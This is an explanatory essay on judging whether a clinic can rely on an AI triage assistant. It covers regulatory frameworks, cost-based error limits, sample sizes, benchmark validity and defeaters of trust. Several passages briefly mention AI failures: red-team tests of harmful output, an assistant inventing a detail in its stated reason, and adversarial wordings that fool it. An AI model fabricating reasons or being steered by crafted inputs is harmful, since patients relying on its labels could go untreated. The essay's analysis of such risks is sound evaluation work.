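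The draft sets out seven steps. A company states the question, defines the context of use, assesses the risk, plans how to establish credibility, carries out the plan, documents the results and any departures from the plan, and decides whether the model is adequate for that use. Risk combines model influence, which is how much the model's output counts relative to other evidence, and decision consequence, which is how bad a wrong decision would be.

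One of the draft's examples is close to the clinic's problem. A drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, so in earlier trials every participant stayed under observation for 24 hours. The company now wants a model to pick out low-risk participants, who can go home. The model alone would decide, so its influence is high. A mistake could leave someone at home without treatment, so the consequence is also high, which makes the risk high. In another example, a model checks how full each vial of a drug is, but staff also measure a sample from every batch. The consequence is still high, but the second check lowers the model's influence, so the risk is medium.

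By this method, the clinic's plan is high-risk because the label alone determines whether a nurse reads a message. If nurses read every message and used the labels only to set the order, the model would have less influence, but overlooking an urgent patient would be just as serious. The FDA wants stricter performance criteria for riskier models, but its draft leaves the figure to be worked out for each use.

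In the EU's AI Act, a system's "intended purpose" is what the provider means it to be used for, including the circumstances of use. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* traces the notion to EU product safety law. The provider has to communicate this purpose to whoever deploys the system. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 3*, a copy of the Act's definitions as amended in 2026, defines "instructions for use" as the information the provider gives deployers about what a system is for and how to use it properly.

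An intended purpose is easier to state for a message sorter than for a general chatbot. Bertuzzi (2025), in a comment under the same title, finds that the idea fits awkwardly with general-purpose systems, and notes that some providers already excluded high-risk uses in their terms. A clinic that built its own sorter on such a model might find that, under the provider's terms, the model was never intended for use with patients.

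The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems. It took effect on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). According to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to products under the sector laws listed in Annex I.

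NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is voluntary and looser, and it sets no thresholds. It recommends that organisations document a system's purposes and the settings where it will be used, and it describes trustworthiness as a balance of several characteristics that depends on the context of use.

Driverless cars have the most concrete specifications of this kind. The 2021 revision of J3016, a standard from the engineering society SAE International, defines an operational design domain as the conditions in which a driving system is designed to work, which can include geography, weather, time of day and type of road. A car that drives with no human ready to take over must be able to stop safely on its own if it is about to leave that domain. The clinic's assistant cannot stop itself in this way. If somebody pastes a hospital letter into the message box, the assistant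 will label it like any other message, so the clinic needs a filter or a person to catch what the specification excludes.

| Text | Term | Who defines the use | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA draft guidance | Context of use | The company relying on the model | Issued as a draft in January 2025; recommendations only |
| EU AI Act | Intended purpose | The provider | Law; high-risk duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
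| NIST framework | Context of use | The organisation applying the framework | Voluntary; January 2023 |
| SAE J3016 | Operational design domain | The maker of the driving system | Industry standard; revised 2021 |

The third column matters most to a buyer. A provider has commercial reasons to describe a system's purpose broadly in its brochure and narrowly in its terms, and neither description has to match what the clinic does with the labels. The clinic should write its own specification first, then check whether the provider's intended purpose covers it.

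### The error limit

Once the use is fixed, the clinic can work out how much error it can bear. For each message marked "routine", it can accept the label or pay a nurse to read the message. Let *p* be the share of "routine" verdicts that are wrong, *E* the cost of a missed urgent message and *c* the cost of a reading. Accepting the label costs *p* × *E* on average, and checking it costs *c*. Accepting is cheaper when

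*p* × *E* < *c*, or equivalently *p* < *c* / *E*.

The error limit is *c* / *E*. If a reading costs 1 unit and a miss costs 200, the limit is 1/200, or 0.5%. The assistant's error rate on "routine" verdicts is 0.23%, which is below the limit, so those verdicts pass. Over a month, accepting all 8,660 of them costs 20 × 200 = 4,000 units in misses, whereas reading them would cost 8,660 units.

If a miss cost 1,000 units, the limit would be 0.1%. The assistant's 20 misses a month would then cost the clinic 20,000 units, more than the 8,660 it saves, so it would fail. The assistant breaks even when a miss costs 433 units, because a nurse has to read 433 "routine" messages, on average, to find one that is urgent.

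The limit applies to the class of outputs that the clinic would accept unchecked. Comparing it with the 5% of urgent messages that the assistant misses, or with its overall error rate of 9.8%, would wrongly fail the assistant. The assistant can also pass for one class of messages and fail for another. It fails for the night messages, where its error rate is 0.8%, because the eight misses cost 1,600 units, more than it would cost to have a nurse read all 1,000 messages. If the clinic decided that missing a sick child cost 1,000 units, the assistant would also fail for the parents' messages, even though they have the lowest measured error rate of any class large enough to judge. At the out-of-hours service where a fifth of messages are urgent, 1.4% of "routine" verdicts are wrong, so an assistant that passes at the clinic fails there if the costs are the same.

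"Urgent" verdicts need a separate calculation because errors in them have different consequences. Since 72% of these verdicts are wrong, checking them is better whenever the loss from acting on a false alarm is more than about 1.4 units. Almost anything the clinic might do for an urgent patient would exceed that, so a nurse reads these messages first.

The derivation assumes that the nurse catches every urgent message she reads. If she catches only a share *s* of them, a reading prevents less harm, and the limit rises to *c* / (*s* × *E*). If she catches 95%, the limit is 0.53%, which is barely higher. If she catches 50%, it is 1%. A careless check therefore makes it rational to tolerate a worse machine, though a more careful check may be the better remedy. The derivation also assumes that the clinic knows *p*, when it only estimates it from a sample, and that twenty misses are exactly twenty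 times as bad as one. The last assumption fails if, for instance, a cluster of misses in one week would close the clinic.

People most resist the assumption that a nurse's time and a patient's harm can be measured on one scale. Instead of asking staff what a missed heart attack is worth, the clinic can ask how many messages it would have a nurse read to find one more urgent patient. A clinic that would not have a nurse read 433 has decided that preventing a miss is worth less than that much nurse time, whether or not it says so. Some harms may still seem wrong to trade against any amount of staff time. The clinic can list those as exclusions and have a nurse read every message that might involve them.

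### Whether the stakes change what is justified

Raising the cost of a miss from 200 to 1,000 changed the decision, although the assistant stayed the same. The nurse should now read the mother's message, but philosophers disagree about whether she has also lost her justification for believing that it is routine.

In philosophy of science, the argument goes back to Richard Rudner, who claimed in 1953 that scientists make value judgments as part of their work as scientists. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so anyone who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In his example, we need stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxin than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Philosophers now call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

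Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept hypotheses at all. They can report a probability and let other people act on it, which is useful because one finding may inform many decisions with different stakes. On this view, the clinic's tester reports 0.23%, and the managers compare it with 0.5% or 0.1%. Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that to report a probability is to accept the hypothesis that the probability has that value, and the scientist has to decide when the evidence for that hypothesis is good enough.

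In 2000, Heather Douglas gave the argument a more practical form by applying it to judgments made long before the final report. Her example was studies of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats, where pathologists disagreed over which slides showed tumours. Someone has to classify the borderline slides, and their choice affects which mistakes are more likely.

The clinic's tester faces the same choice over a message that says "a bit short of breath since Tuesday". If she counts such messages as urgent, the assistant's misses go up. It has 20 now, and 24 more would take it past the 0.5% limit. Gregor Betz has defended the older ideal of value-free science by arguing that researchers can state their uncertainty instead of resolving it. The tester could do this by reporting a range, with the borderline messages counted both ways. That works as long as the whole range is on one side of the limit.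 If it straddles the limit, somebody has to decide whether borderline messages are urgent, and that decision belongs in the specification's definition of "urgent", written before anyone knows how the assistant scored.

Epistemologists have a parallel dispute about belief itself. Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath, in a 2002 paper, imagine someone waiting for a train in Boston who hears from a fellow passenger that it makes all the small stops, including Foxboro. If she is going to see friends farther down the line, the passenger's word seems good enough. If her career depends on reaching Foxboro quickly, she seems to need to check. They conclude that a person is justified in believing something only if it is rational for her to act as though it were true, so two people with the same evidence can differ in what they are justified in believing, a view known as pragmatic encroachment. It implies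 that when a miss carries a loss of 1,000 units, the nurse is no longer justified in believing that the mother's message is routine.

Critics answer that the stakes change only what it is prudent to do. Jessica Brown describes a surgeon who saw a patient that morning and knows which kidney to remove, but rightly checks the notes before operating because removing the wrong one would be a disaster. If that description makes sense, a person can know something and still have good reason to check it. Jennifer Nagel explains the train cases by suggesting that people with a lot to lose tend to want more evidence before they make up their minds, so readers may assume that the anxious traveller is less sure. When David Rose and colleagues put such cases to people in many countries, higher stakes made no real difference to whether people said that someone knew.

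The critics have the stronger argument in the clinic's case. It would be strange if a change in a compensation scheme could take away a nurse's justification for a belief about a rash when she had learned nothing new about the rash or the assistant. But both sides agree that the stakes affect whether she may act without checking, and at the clinic, relying on the label mostly means acting on it. Even Conee and Feldman, who oppose encroachment, grant that the standard for calling something "reliable" varies with how important it is to rely on it. The clinic does best to record its error rate and its limit separately, so that if the consequences of a miss change next year, it can redo the comparison without repeating the test.

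### Compared with what

The error limit compares accepting a label with having a nurse check it. Whether to use the assistant at all is a wider question, and the answer depends on the alternative. Suppose that nurses who read messages miss 5% of the urgent ones, because they are tired or the patient is vague. The monthly totals are then as follows:

| How the clinic handles its messages | Readings | Urgent messages missed | Cost if a miss is 200 | Cost if a miss is 1,000 |
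|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect sorting and perfect nurses | 400 | 0 | 400 | 400 |
| Nurses read everything | 10,000 | 20 | 14,000 | 30,000 |
| Assistant sorts, nurses read "urgent" | 1,340 | 39 | 9,140 | 40,340 |
| Nobody reads anything | 0 | 400 | 80,000 | 400,000 |

Comparing performance with perfection shows how much room for improvement is left, but requiring perfection would rule out both the assistant and the nurses.

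The fairest comparison is usually with the current human process, but it is easy to get wrong. In this example, misses nearly double when the clinic brings in the assistant, even though the assistant and the nurses each catch 95% of urgent messages. The assistant misses 20, and the nurses, who still read what it passes on, miss 5% of the remaining 380, which is another 19. Calling the assistant as good as a nurse would therefore be true but misleading. The saved reading time is worth the extra misses at 200 units a miss, but not at 1,000.

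The comparison should also use the clinic's actual process. If the nurses have time for only 5,000 messages a month and take them in no particular order, they never open half of the urgent ones. They also miss 5% of the urgent ones they do open, which brings their total to 210 missed, far more than the assistant's 39.

Almost any program looks good compared with no service. One that found only one urgent message in ten would save the clinic nearly 8,000 units a month compared with leaving all its mail unread. That saving counts in favor of using the program only if the mail would otherwise go unread, and even then the clinic should ask whether something better is available.

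Doing better than the alternative can also be too low a standard. Ferrario and colleagues make this point about complementarity, where a person and an AI system together do better than either does alone. A weak system and an unskilled person can achieve this and still perform badly, and the measure doesn't count the training, monitoring and slower decisions that cooperation involves. The clinic should therefore hold the assistant to its error limit as well as to the nurses' record, and count the running costs. If each miss costs 200 units, the assistant saves 4,860 units a month compared with nurses who read everything, so its licence, the staff training and the regular audits together have to cost less than that.

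## Gathering evidence that the system is reliable enough

The clinic will let the assistant's "routine" verdicts stand if fewer than 0.5% of them are wrong. The true share is 0.23%, but the clinic doesn't know that yet. Staff can only estimate it by reading some of the messages behind those verdicts and counting the urgent ones. The conclusions they can draw depend on how many messages they read, how closely those resemble the ones the assistant will handle, and how often the readers are mistaken.

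### How many messages to check

Suppose that clinicians read *n* messages marked "routine" and find no urgent ones. If the true error rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still plausible, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, or equivalently *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After *n* cases without an error, the clinic can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 3/*n*, meaning that a system with a higher rate would get through *n* cases without an error less than one time in twenty. To show at this confidence level that the error rate is below 0.5%, the clinic needs 600 cases without an error.

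Drug researchers use the rule when nobody in a trial suffers a suspected side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30, and advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for the effect. The clinic should likewise ask how carefully its readers checked the messages, since 600 messages are weaker evidence if a tired nurse only skimmed them.

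The rule also makes some reassuring results look weaker. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies it to the sets of prompts that developers use to test whether a model will produce harmful output. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, its true rate could still be as high as 0.57%, or one in 174. A model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts would pass all 313 prompts in StrongREJECT, one of these sets, 73% of the time.

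A good system can also fail a test that allows no misses. At an error rate of 0.23%, the clinic should expect its assistant to miss one or two in 600 verdicts, so the assistant has only a one-in-four chance of missing none. The clinic can fix this by checking more messages and allowing some misses. Under the test in each row below, a system with a true error rate of 0.5% or higher would pass less than 5% of the time.

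| "Routine" verdicts checked | Misses allowed | Chance that the clinic's assistant passes |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0 | 25% |
| 1,600 | 3 | 50% |
| 3,500 | 10 | 81% |
| 6,000 | 20 | 96% |

The third plan seems to offer the best value. It requires 3,500 units if one nurse reads each message once, which is less than the 4,860 units the assistant would save the clinic in a month. The clinic handles that many "routine" verdicts in about 12 days.

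The clinic has to choose its test plan before testing starts and count every attempt. A system exactly at the 0.5% limit has about a 5% chance of passing by luck. If a supplier submits 14 slightly different versions of such a system, there is a more than 50% chance that at least one passes.

The cases also have to be independent. If an outbreak brings in 100 near-identical messages about the same rash, checking all of them is closer to checking one message than to checking 100. A random sample from several weeks of mail is therefore better than a sample from one busy fortnight. Each class of messages that the clinic wants to judge separately needs its own sample, which is hard to collect for small groups of patients.

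Testing alone is impractical when the acceptable failure rate is very low. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that certifying a failure rate of one in a billion would take about three billion runs without a failure. Even for a limit of one in a million, the clinic would need three million verdicts without a failure, or 29 years of mail. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) tries to reduce such numbers by learning which inputs tend to cause failures and concentrating the test on them. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue that engineers reach such low rates in aircraft and similar systems only because they also understand almost completely how the system works, which nobody can yet do for machine learning. They would put simpler, well-understood safeguards around the AI instead. At the clinic, one safeguard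 could be a fixed rule that sends every message containing "chest pain" to a nurse.

### Why a benchmark score seldom settles it

A supplier can offer a benchmark score from a much larger test for free. A score from 10,000 questions has very little sampling error, but it may not measure what the clinic needs to know.

Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. To examine it, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks for the abilities they require. They found that many benchmarks required abilities other than the one they were supposed to measure, or lacked questions across the full range of difficulty. A medical benchmark made up of exam questions could have both faults as a test for clinical use. Exam questions state the relevant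 symptoms clearly and test whether the candidate knows what they mean, whereas a patient may write only "not feeling right since the new tablets" and leave out most of the relevant facts.

Models may also have seen a benchmark's questions in training, so a good score may reflect memory. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. Many of them depend on formulas from specialist papers, yet OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 46 without access to the web, compared with 49 with it. Chandra and colleagues infer that the leading models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. Their own answers were protected from memorisation because they were unpublished, but a benchmark that has been public for a year lacks that protection. The clinic's old messages have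 it, provided that nobody has passed them to a developer.

The answer key can be wrong as well. τ-bench, a widely used test of AI agents, includes 50 tasks in which a simulated airline customer wants, for example, a refund or a changed booking. Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of them, including wrong answers and ambiguous instructions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) compares results on all 50 tasks with results on the 26 sound ones. Without the flawed tasks, every agent's accuracy rose, and most agents also appeared better at judging their own success. An agent that is confident in a correct solution will seem overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

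Something similar happened with the physics problems. Chandra and colleagues first thought that GPT-6 Astra had failed several more of them. When they checked with the experts who wrote those problems, they found subtle mistakes in the experts' solutions, and the model's answer matched the corrected one every time. As models improve, a growing share of their apparent errors will come from mistakes in the answer key.

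Checkers' mistakes matter a great deal when the error limit is low. If the clinicians who check the assistant wrongly call one routine message in 200 urgent, then among 3,500 verdicts they would report about 8 real misses and about 17 false ones, and a good assistant would fail a test that allows ten. A second clinician should therefore reread every apparent miss, along with a random sample of the verdicts that seemed correct, because rechecking the apparent misses alone can only lower the number of misses counted.

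The clinic might want to save money by having another language model do the checking. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) offers a way to test whether a system's true failure rate exceeds a chosen threshold when the judge is an imperfect AI. The method compares the failure rate that the judge reports with a corrected version of the threshold.

### Getting the same result again

Many benchmark scores come from a single run, but a language model can answer the same question differently the next time. Rabanser and colleagues measured this and other properties that an average score doesn't show. They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models attempted the 26 airline tasks and GAIA, a set of 165 general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. Each model attempted every task five times, with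 the temperature set to zero where possible to remove the deliberate randomness from its choice of words.

They divide reliability into four dimensions, which they took from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and measure them with twelve metrics. The simplest is outcome consistency. If *p̂ₜ* is the share of attempts at task *t* that succeed, and there are *T* tasks, then

outcome consistency = (1/*T*) × Σ (2*p̂ₜ* − 1)².

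The formula compares the variance of the results with the largest possible variance. The variance of a pass-or-fail result is *p̂*(1 − *p̂*), which is at most 0.25, so the score is 1 − *p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/0.25, which simplifies to (2*p̂* − 1)². A task scores 1 if the agent always solves it or always fails it, and 0.04 if the agent solves it three times in five.

The consistency metric separates agents that have the same accuracy. One agent might solve the same 60 tasks out of 100 every time, while another solves each task three times in five. Both are right 60% of the time, but the first has a consistency of 1 and the second has a consistency of 0.04. A business could give the first agent the 60 tasks it can do and leave the rest to its staff, but it would have to check all of the second agent's work.

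| Dimension | What Rabanser and colleagues measured | What changed in newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated attempts have the same outcome, follow similar steps and cost about the same | Outcome consistency stayed low, and smaller models often did as well as larger ones or better |
| Robustness | How much accuracy remains after tool faults, changes of data format and rewording of the instructions | Most models already coped well with faults and formats; rewording still caused failures, with modest gains in the latest models |
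| Predictability | Whether an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, and whether it is higher for successes than for failures | The match improved noticeably; the ability to tell successes from failures improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA |
| Safety | How often an agent breaks rules, and how serious the consequences are | Violations became much rarer; wrong charges and refunds remained the most common kind |

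The overall score, which averages the first three dimensions, rose only slightly over 24 months of releases. It improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the score because averaging would hide a rare disaster.

The evidence includes only 26 airline tasks, so by the rule of three, even an agent that solved all of them could have an error rate of about 11%. Each benchmark was run with only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, and an AI judge decided which actions broke the rules. Setting the temperature to zero may also have made the agents look more consistent than they are in ordinary use.

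They also consider the objection that reliability needs no separate measurement, because a capable enough model will be reliable anyway. They accept this for a model that is always right, but think current models are too far from perfection for it to matter. Later results give some reason to doubt that reply. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 more recent models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times.

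On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. Kelly and colleagues then calculated how often a model would answer all four variants in a family correctly four times each. By this standard, the same five models averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Small differences between models also grew. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind when all 16 answers had to be right.

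The drop is smaller than it would be if errors were random. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time. If its answers had been independent, all sixteen would have been right only 70% of the time, but they were all right 92.4% of the time because its errors were concentrated on a few questions that it got wrong nearly every time. These errors are easier to deal with, since a test will reveal them and someone can write a rule to catch them. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model never got right and the other half from questions it got right only sometimes.

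Accuracy and consistency were also closely correlated. The models ranked in almost the same order on the stricter measure as on a single try, and only two neighbouring pairs changed places. That supports the objection to some extent, at least for short questions. Seeing the stricter score would seldom change which of these models someone chose, though it might make her much less willing to leave any of them unsupervised.

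The 86% does not show that models are less dependable than people. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier group had failed, so the exam is harder for models than everyday questions would be. People were right 91% of the time, even after Kelly and colleagues had dropped the questions that people found hardest. That figure also comes from people answering one question from each family, once, so it does not measure whether they would be right sixteen times in a row.

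For the clinic, the single-try error rate is the right one to compare with the limit, because each message gets one verdict. Consistency matters if a worried patient sends the same message twice, or if an auditor reruns an old case to find out what went wrong. It matters most for agents that must get many steps right in a row. If its errors are independent, an agent that gets each of 20 steps right 98% of the time will complete the whole job only about 67% of the time.

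### From one task to the next

When people test each other, they can usually generalise from the results. A doctor who can diagnose a rare disease can also read a date or count the tablets in a photograph, so nobody tests her on those. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, point out that employers generalise in this way whenever they hire, and that doing so fails for AI.

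Dell'Acqua and colleagues called the uneven boundary of what AI can do the "jagged frontier" in a 2023 paper on a field experiment with knowledge workers. AI can do some very difficult tasks but fails at some that seem trivial. For example, GPT-6 Astra used tools to solve 98% of the research problems in physics, and answered 96.8% of the easy questions in Humanity's First Exam without them. Models tended to do better in the exam categories where people did worse. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, while the models did badly at counting objects and reading text in pictures.

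A model that answers one question correctly may even fail a nearly identical one. In one family of questions about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant but hardly ever failed the other three. Kelly and colleagues found that failing one question only weakly predicted failing its close relatives. The clinic therefore cannot assume that an assistant will sort photographed letters well just because it sorts typed messages well, or that it will notice a patient has taken twice the prescribed dose just because it recognises a heart attack.

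Testing a system on every task separately is expensive, so researchers have tried to predict success from what a task demands. Zhou and colleagues built 18 scales of demand, which cover abilities such as logical reasoning, knowledge of several fields, and features such as how unusual a question is. A language model follows written rubrics to rate each question from 0 to 5 or above on every scale. An AI system's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. A system with an ability of 2 on a scale will probably fail a question that requires level 4, and the scale identifies which demand was too high.

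Zhou and colleagues then trained a simple statistical program to predict, from these ratings, whether each of 15 language models would answer a given question correctly. They measured how often the program gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction would score 1. The program scored 0.84 on questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on tasks it had never seen, and 0.75 on entirely new benchmarks. A model's average score alone can't distinguish between these questions, because it gives each one the same chance of success.

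A score of 0.75 would be useful to the clinic but not sufficient. Suppose a predictor that good ranked the 8,660 "routine" verdicts by risk. If its scores followed two bell curves of equal width, one for right verdicts and one for wrong ones, the riskiest fifth would contain about 11 of the 20 misses. Having nurses read those 1,732 messages would take 1,732 units and prevent misses worth up to 2,200, a modest gain. Nobody would read the messages from the other nine urgent patients. The 0.75 score also comes from older models answering text-only questions, and Zhou and colleagues had few questions hard enough to challenge the best of those models.

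Predictability could still change which system the clinic buys. *PredictaBoard* (2025) describes two systems, one of which is more accurate on average but has failures that are harder to predict. If users reject answers that look risky and tolerate errors in at most 1%, 5% or 10% of the rest, they can use more answers from the less accurate system. Prunty and colleagues likewise consider a weaker system that fails systematically much easier to deploy than a stronger one that fails unpredictably, because staff can arrange to take over the cases the weaker system cannot handle.

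Prunty and colleagues also applied the idea to ordinary jobs. They profiled six AI systems on core mental abilities and asked 410 employees in six fields which abilities mattered most in their work. The result is a score for how well a system suits a duty. The employees rated only relative importance, so a high score does not show that the system is good enough. Prunty and colleagues recommend using the score to choose what to pilot, not to replace the pilot. A clinic could reasonably use it to decide whether to try AI on messages or on appointment letters.

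### Which evidence counts for more

The supplier's benchmark is the weakest evidence the clinic is likely to see. The supplier chose the test, the questions didn't come from the clinic, and the score is for one particular configuration. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) lists the parts of a language-model service that can change and affect an assessment, including the model, the prompt, the filters and the routing of requests. A benchmark can still rule systems out. If an assistant does badly on clearly written messages, the clinic has little reason to try it on vague ones.

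A test set of the clinic's own old messages is much better, because the messages come from the clinic's own patients and are judged by its own definition of "urgent". The clinic may also know what happened to the patients afterwards, which helps with disputed cases. If a patient whose message looked routine was in hospital the following day, the clinicians should look at the message again. The clinic can also reuse the set to compare two suppliers or check a new release, as long as it keeps the messages away from the developers. However, testing on old messages won't find problems with the live connection, such as attachments that never reach the assistant, and the messages may come from a quieter season.

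In a silent trial, the assistant labels live mail while nurses read every message as usual, without seeing the labels. This adds no risk for patients and keeps the nurses' judgments independent of the assistant's. It also tests the assistant on current messages, including at night and at weekends, through the software that will deliver them. The trial adds little work because the nurses would read the messages anyway, but a second clinician has to settle disagreements between the nurses and the assistant, and reread some of the messages on which they agree. Within a fortnight the clinic would have the 3,500 "routine" labels it needs, though a month or more would give it a more varied sample.

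A silent trial cannot show how people behave once the labels are in use. Nurses might read "urgent" messages less carefully after repeated false alarms, and patients might write differently once they know that software reads their messages first. These effects appear only in live use, and the clinic will detect them only if someone checks. The clinic could let the labels decide which messages nurses read, while a clinician promptly reads a random tenth of the "routine" ones. That would yield 866 checked labels a month, so a sample of 3,500 would take about four months. Live use comes last because a missed urgent message can then harm a patient. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an organisation should require minimum levels of consistency and safety before an agent moves from a pilot into service.

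This order assumes samples of similar size and equally careful checking. A hundred live verdicts without a miss show only that the error rate is probably below 3%, which is six times the clinic's limit. A well-run test on 3,500 old messages is better evidence.

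## When a weakness becomes a reason not to rely

Suppose the assistant passes its test and the clinic starts leaving "routine" messages unread. A week later, a nurse notices that one of the assistant's one-line reasons cites a normal temperature that the patient never mentioned. The clinic has to decide whether it is still justified in relying on the assistant, and for which messages. Every system has weaknesses, so the clinic can't drop the assistant whenever it finds one, but a good test result doesn't permanently settle whether to rely on it.

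### How a defeater changes the odds

According to Pollock's *Justification and Defeat* (1994), most reasons create only a presumption in favour of a conclusion, which a defeater can remove. Pollock remarks that researchers had always recognised rebutting defeaters, which count against the conclusion itself, but had sometimes overlooked undercutting defeaters, which count only against the support for it. A clinic could easily overlook them too, because an undercutting defeater gives no sign that anything is wrong with the patient.

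Probability shows how much damage a defeater does. Before the assistant reads a message, the odds that it is urgent are 400 to 9,600, or 1 to 24. The assistant gives a "routine" label to 5% of urgent messages and 90% of routine ones. Dividing 5% by 90% gives the label's likelihood ratio, 1/18, which measures how strongly the label counts against urgency. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives the odds after the label:

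1/24 × 1/18 = 1/432.

That is one urgent message for every 432 routine ones, or a risk of 0.23%. If the ratio were 1, the label would be equally common among urgent and routine messages, so the nurse would learn nothing from it.

An undercutting defeater moves the ratio towards 1. Suppose a patient writes "Is this normal?" and attaches a photo of a swollen leg. The assistant can't read photos, so it would give the same label whatever the photo showed. If messages with photos are urgent as often as other messages, the risk is back at 4%, eight times the clinic's limit of 0.5%. A nurse therefore has to read the message.

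A rebutting defeater adds contrary evidence with its own ratio and leaves the label's ratio unchanged. If the receptionist mentions that a patient sounded breathless on the phone, and breathlessness is 20 times as common among urgent patients as among the rest, the odds rise to 20/432, a risk of 4.4%. That is close to the risk for the photo, but stronger contrary evidence, such as news that the patient has collapsed, could raise the risk to nearly 100%, whereas undercutting alone only returns it to about what it was before the label.

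Partial defeat can be enough to break the limit. If the assistant misses more than about 11% of urgent messages of some kind, instead of 5%, its "routine" labels on that kind are no longer good enough. Contrary evidence breaks the limit if it is a little over twice as common among urgent patients as among others, unless the assistant has already taken it into account. If the patient mentioned his breathlessness in the message, the nurse would be counting it twice by treating it as new evidence.

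The defeater itself may be uncertain. If there is a chance *q* that a fault has made the labels worthless, the risk behind a "routine" label is

*q* × 4% + (1 − *q*) × 0.23%,

which exceeds 0.5% once *q* is above about 7%. A report of a fault can therefore be a good reason to read the messages even if it is probably false.

Baker-Hytch and Benton, in *Defeatism Defeated*, doubt that probability can explain defeat in this way. If a visitor's evidence includes the fact that some widgets are red, learning that red lamps are shining on them cannot make that fact less probable. If her evidence is only that they look red, it gives her no reason to prefer "they are red" to "they are not red but look it", since either would explain how they look. She then seems never to have had knowledge for the lamps to defeat. A "routine" label has the same limitation, because an urgent message that the assistant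 missed would also be labelled "routine". The clinic can answer this difficulty because it also has test results, which show that the assistant misses only about 20 urgent messages in every 10,000 messages.

### What each of the five conditions attacks

The five conditions described at the start threaten different parts of the case for relying on the assistant.

| Condition | What it attacks | What may survive |
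|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | One statement | The label, if it did not depend on that statement |
| Systematic bias | A class of cases, or errors in one direction | Labels on other patients' messages |
| Distribution shift | The relevance of the track record | Labels on familiar kinds of message |
| Adversarial vulnerability | The assumption that nobody selects the errors | Labels that nobody has tried to influence |
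| Miscalibration | The signal used to choose which outputs to accept | The average error rate over all labels |

These are mostly undercutting defeaters. If the nurse finds that the patient never mentioned his temperature, she loses a reason to think he is well. Finding that he wrote "39.5" would be a rebutting defeater, because it would give her a reason to think he is ill.

When an assistant is biased against one group, its overall error rate can understate the risk for that group and overstate it for everyone else. Suppose 1,000 of the month's messages come from patients writing in a second language. Of these, 4% are urgent, and they include 12 of the assistant's 20 misses. If the assistant correctly labels 90% of this group's routine messages, it labels 876 of the group's messages "routine", including the 12 misses. About 1.4% of those labels are wrong, nearly three times the limit. The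 error rate on the other patients' "routine" messages is only 0.10%. The clinic should have nurses read the 876 messages and can rely on the remaining labels with more confidence than before.

Distribution shift leaves the clinic not knowing what the likelihood ratio is, whereas the unreadable photo makes it 1. If an outbreak brings in unfamiliar symptoms, the assistant may handle them as well as it handled earlier ones, but the old test is no longer good evidence that it does.

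The error rate of one wrong "routine" label in 433 applies to messages that nobody chose for their effect on the assistant. Someone who discovers a wording that fools it can use that wording every time, so an error that was rare in the test may become common. Miscalibration does no harm if the clinic ignores the assistant's stated confidence, but it matters if staff use that confidence to decide which labels to accept.

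### "It sometimes hallucinates, so never rely on it"

The invented temperature is not enough reason to reject every system that hallucinates, though some people would draw that conclusion. *From Hallucination to Reliability* (2025) argues that no refinement of a generative model's design will stop it from hallucinating, so this rule would exclude all generative models. The same standard would exclude thermometers, textbooks and the nurses who would replace the assistant, since all of them are sometimes wrong.

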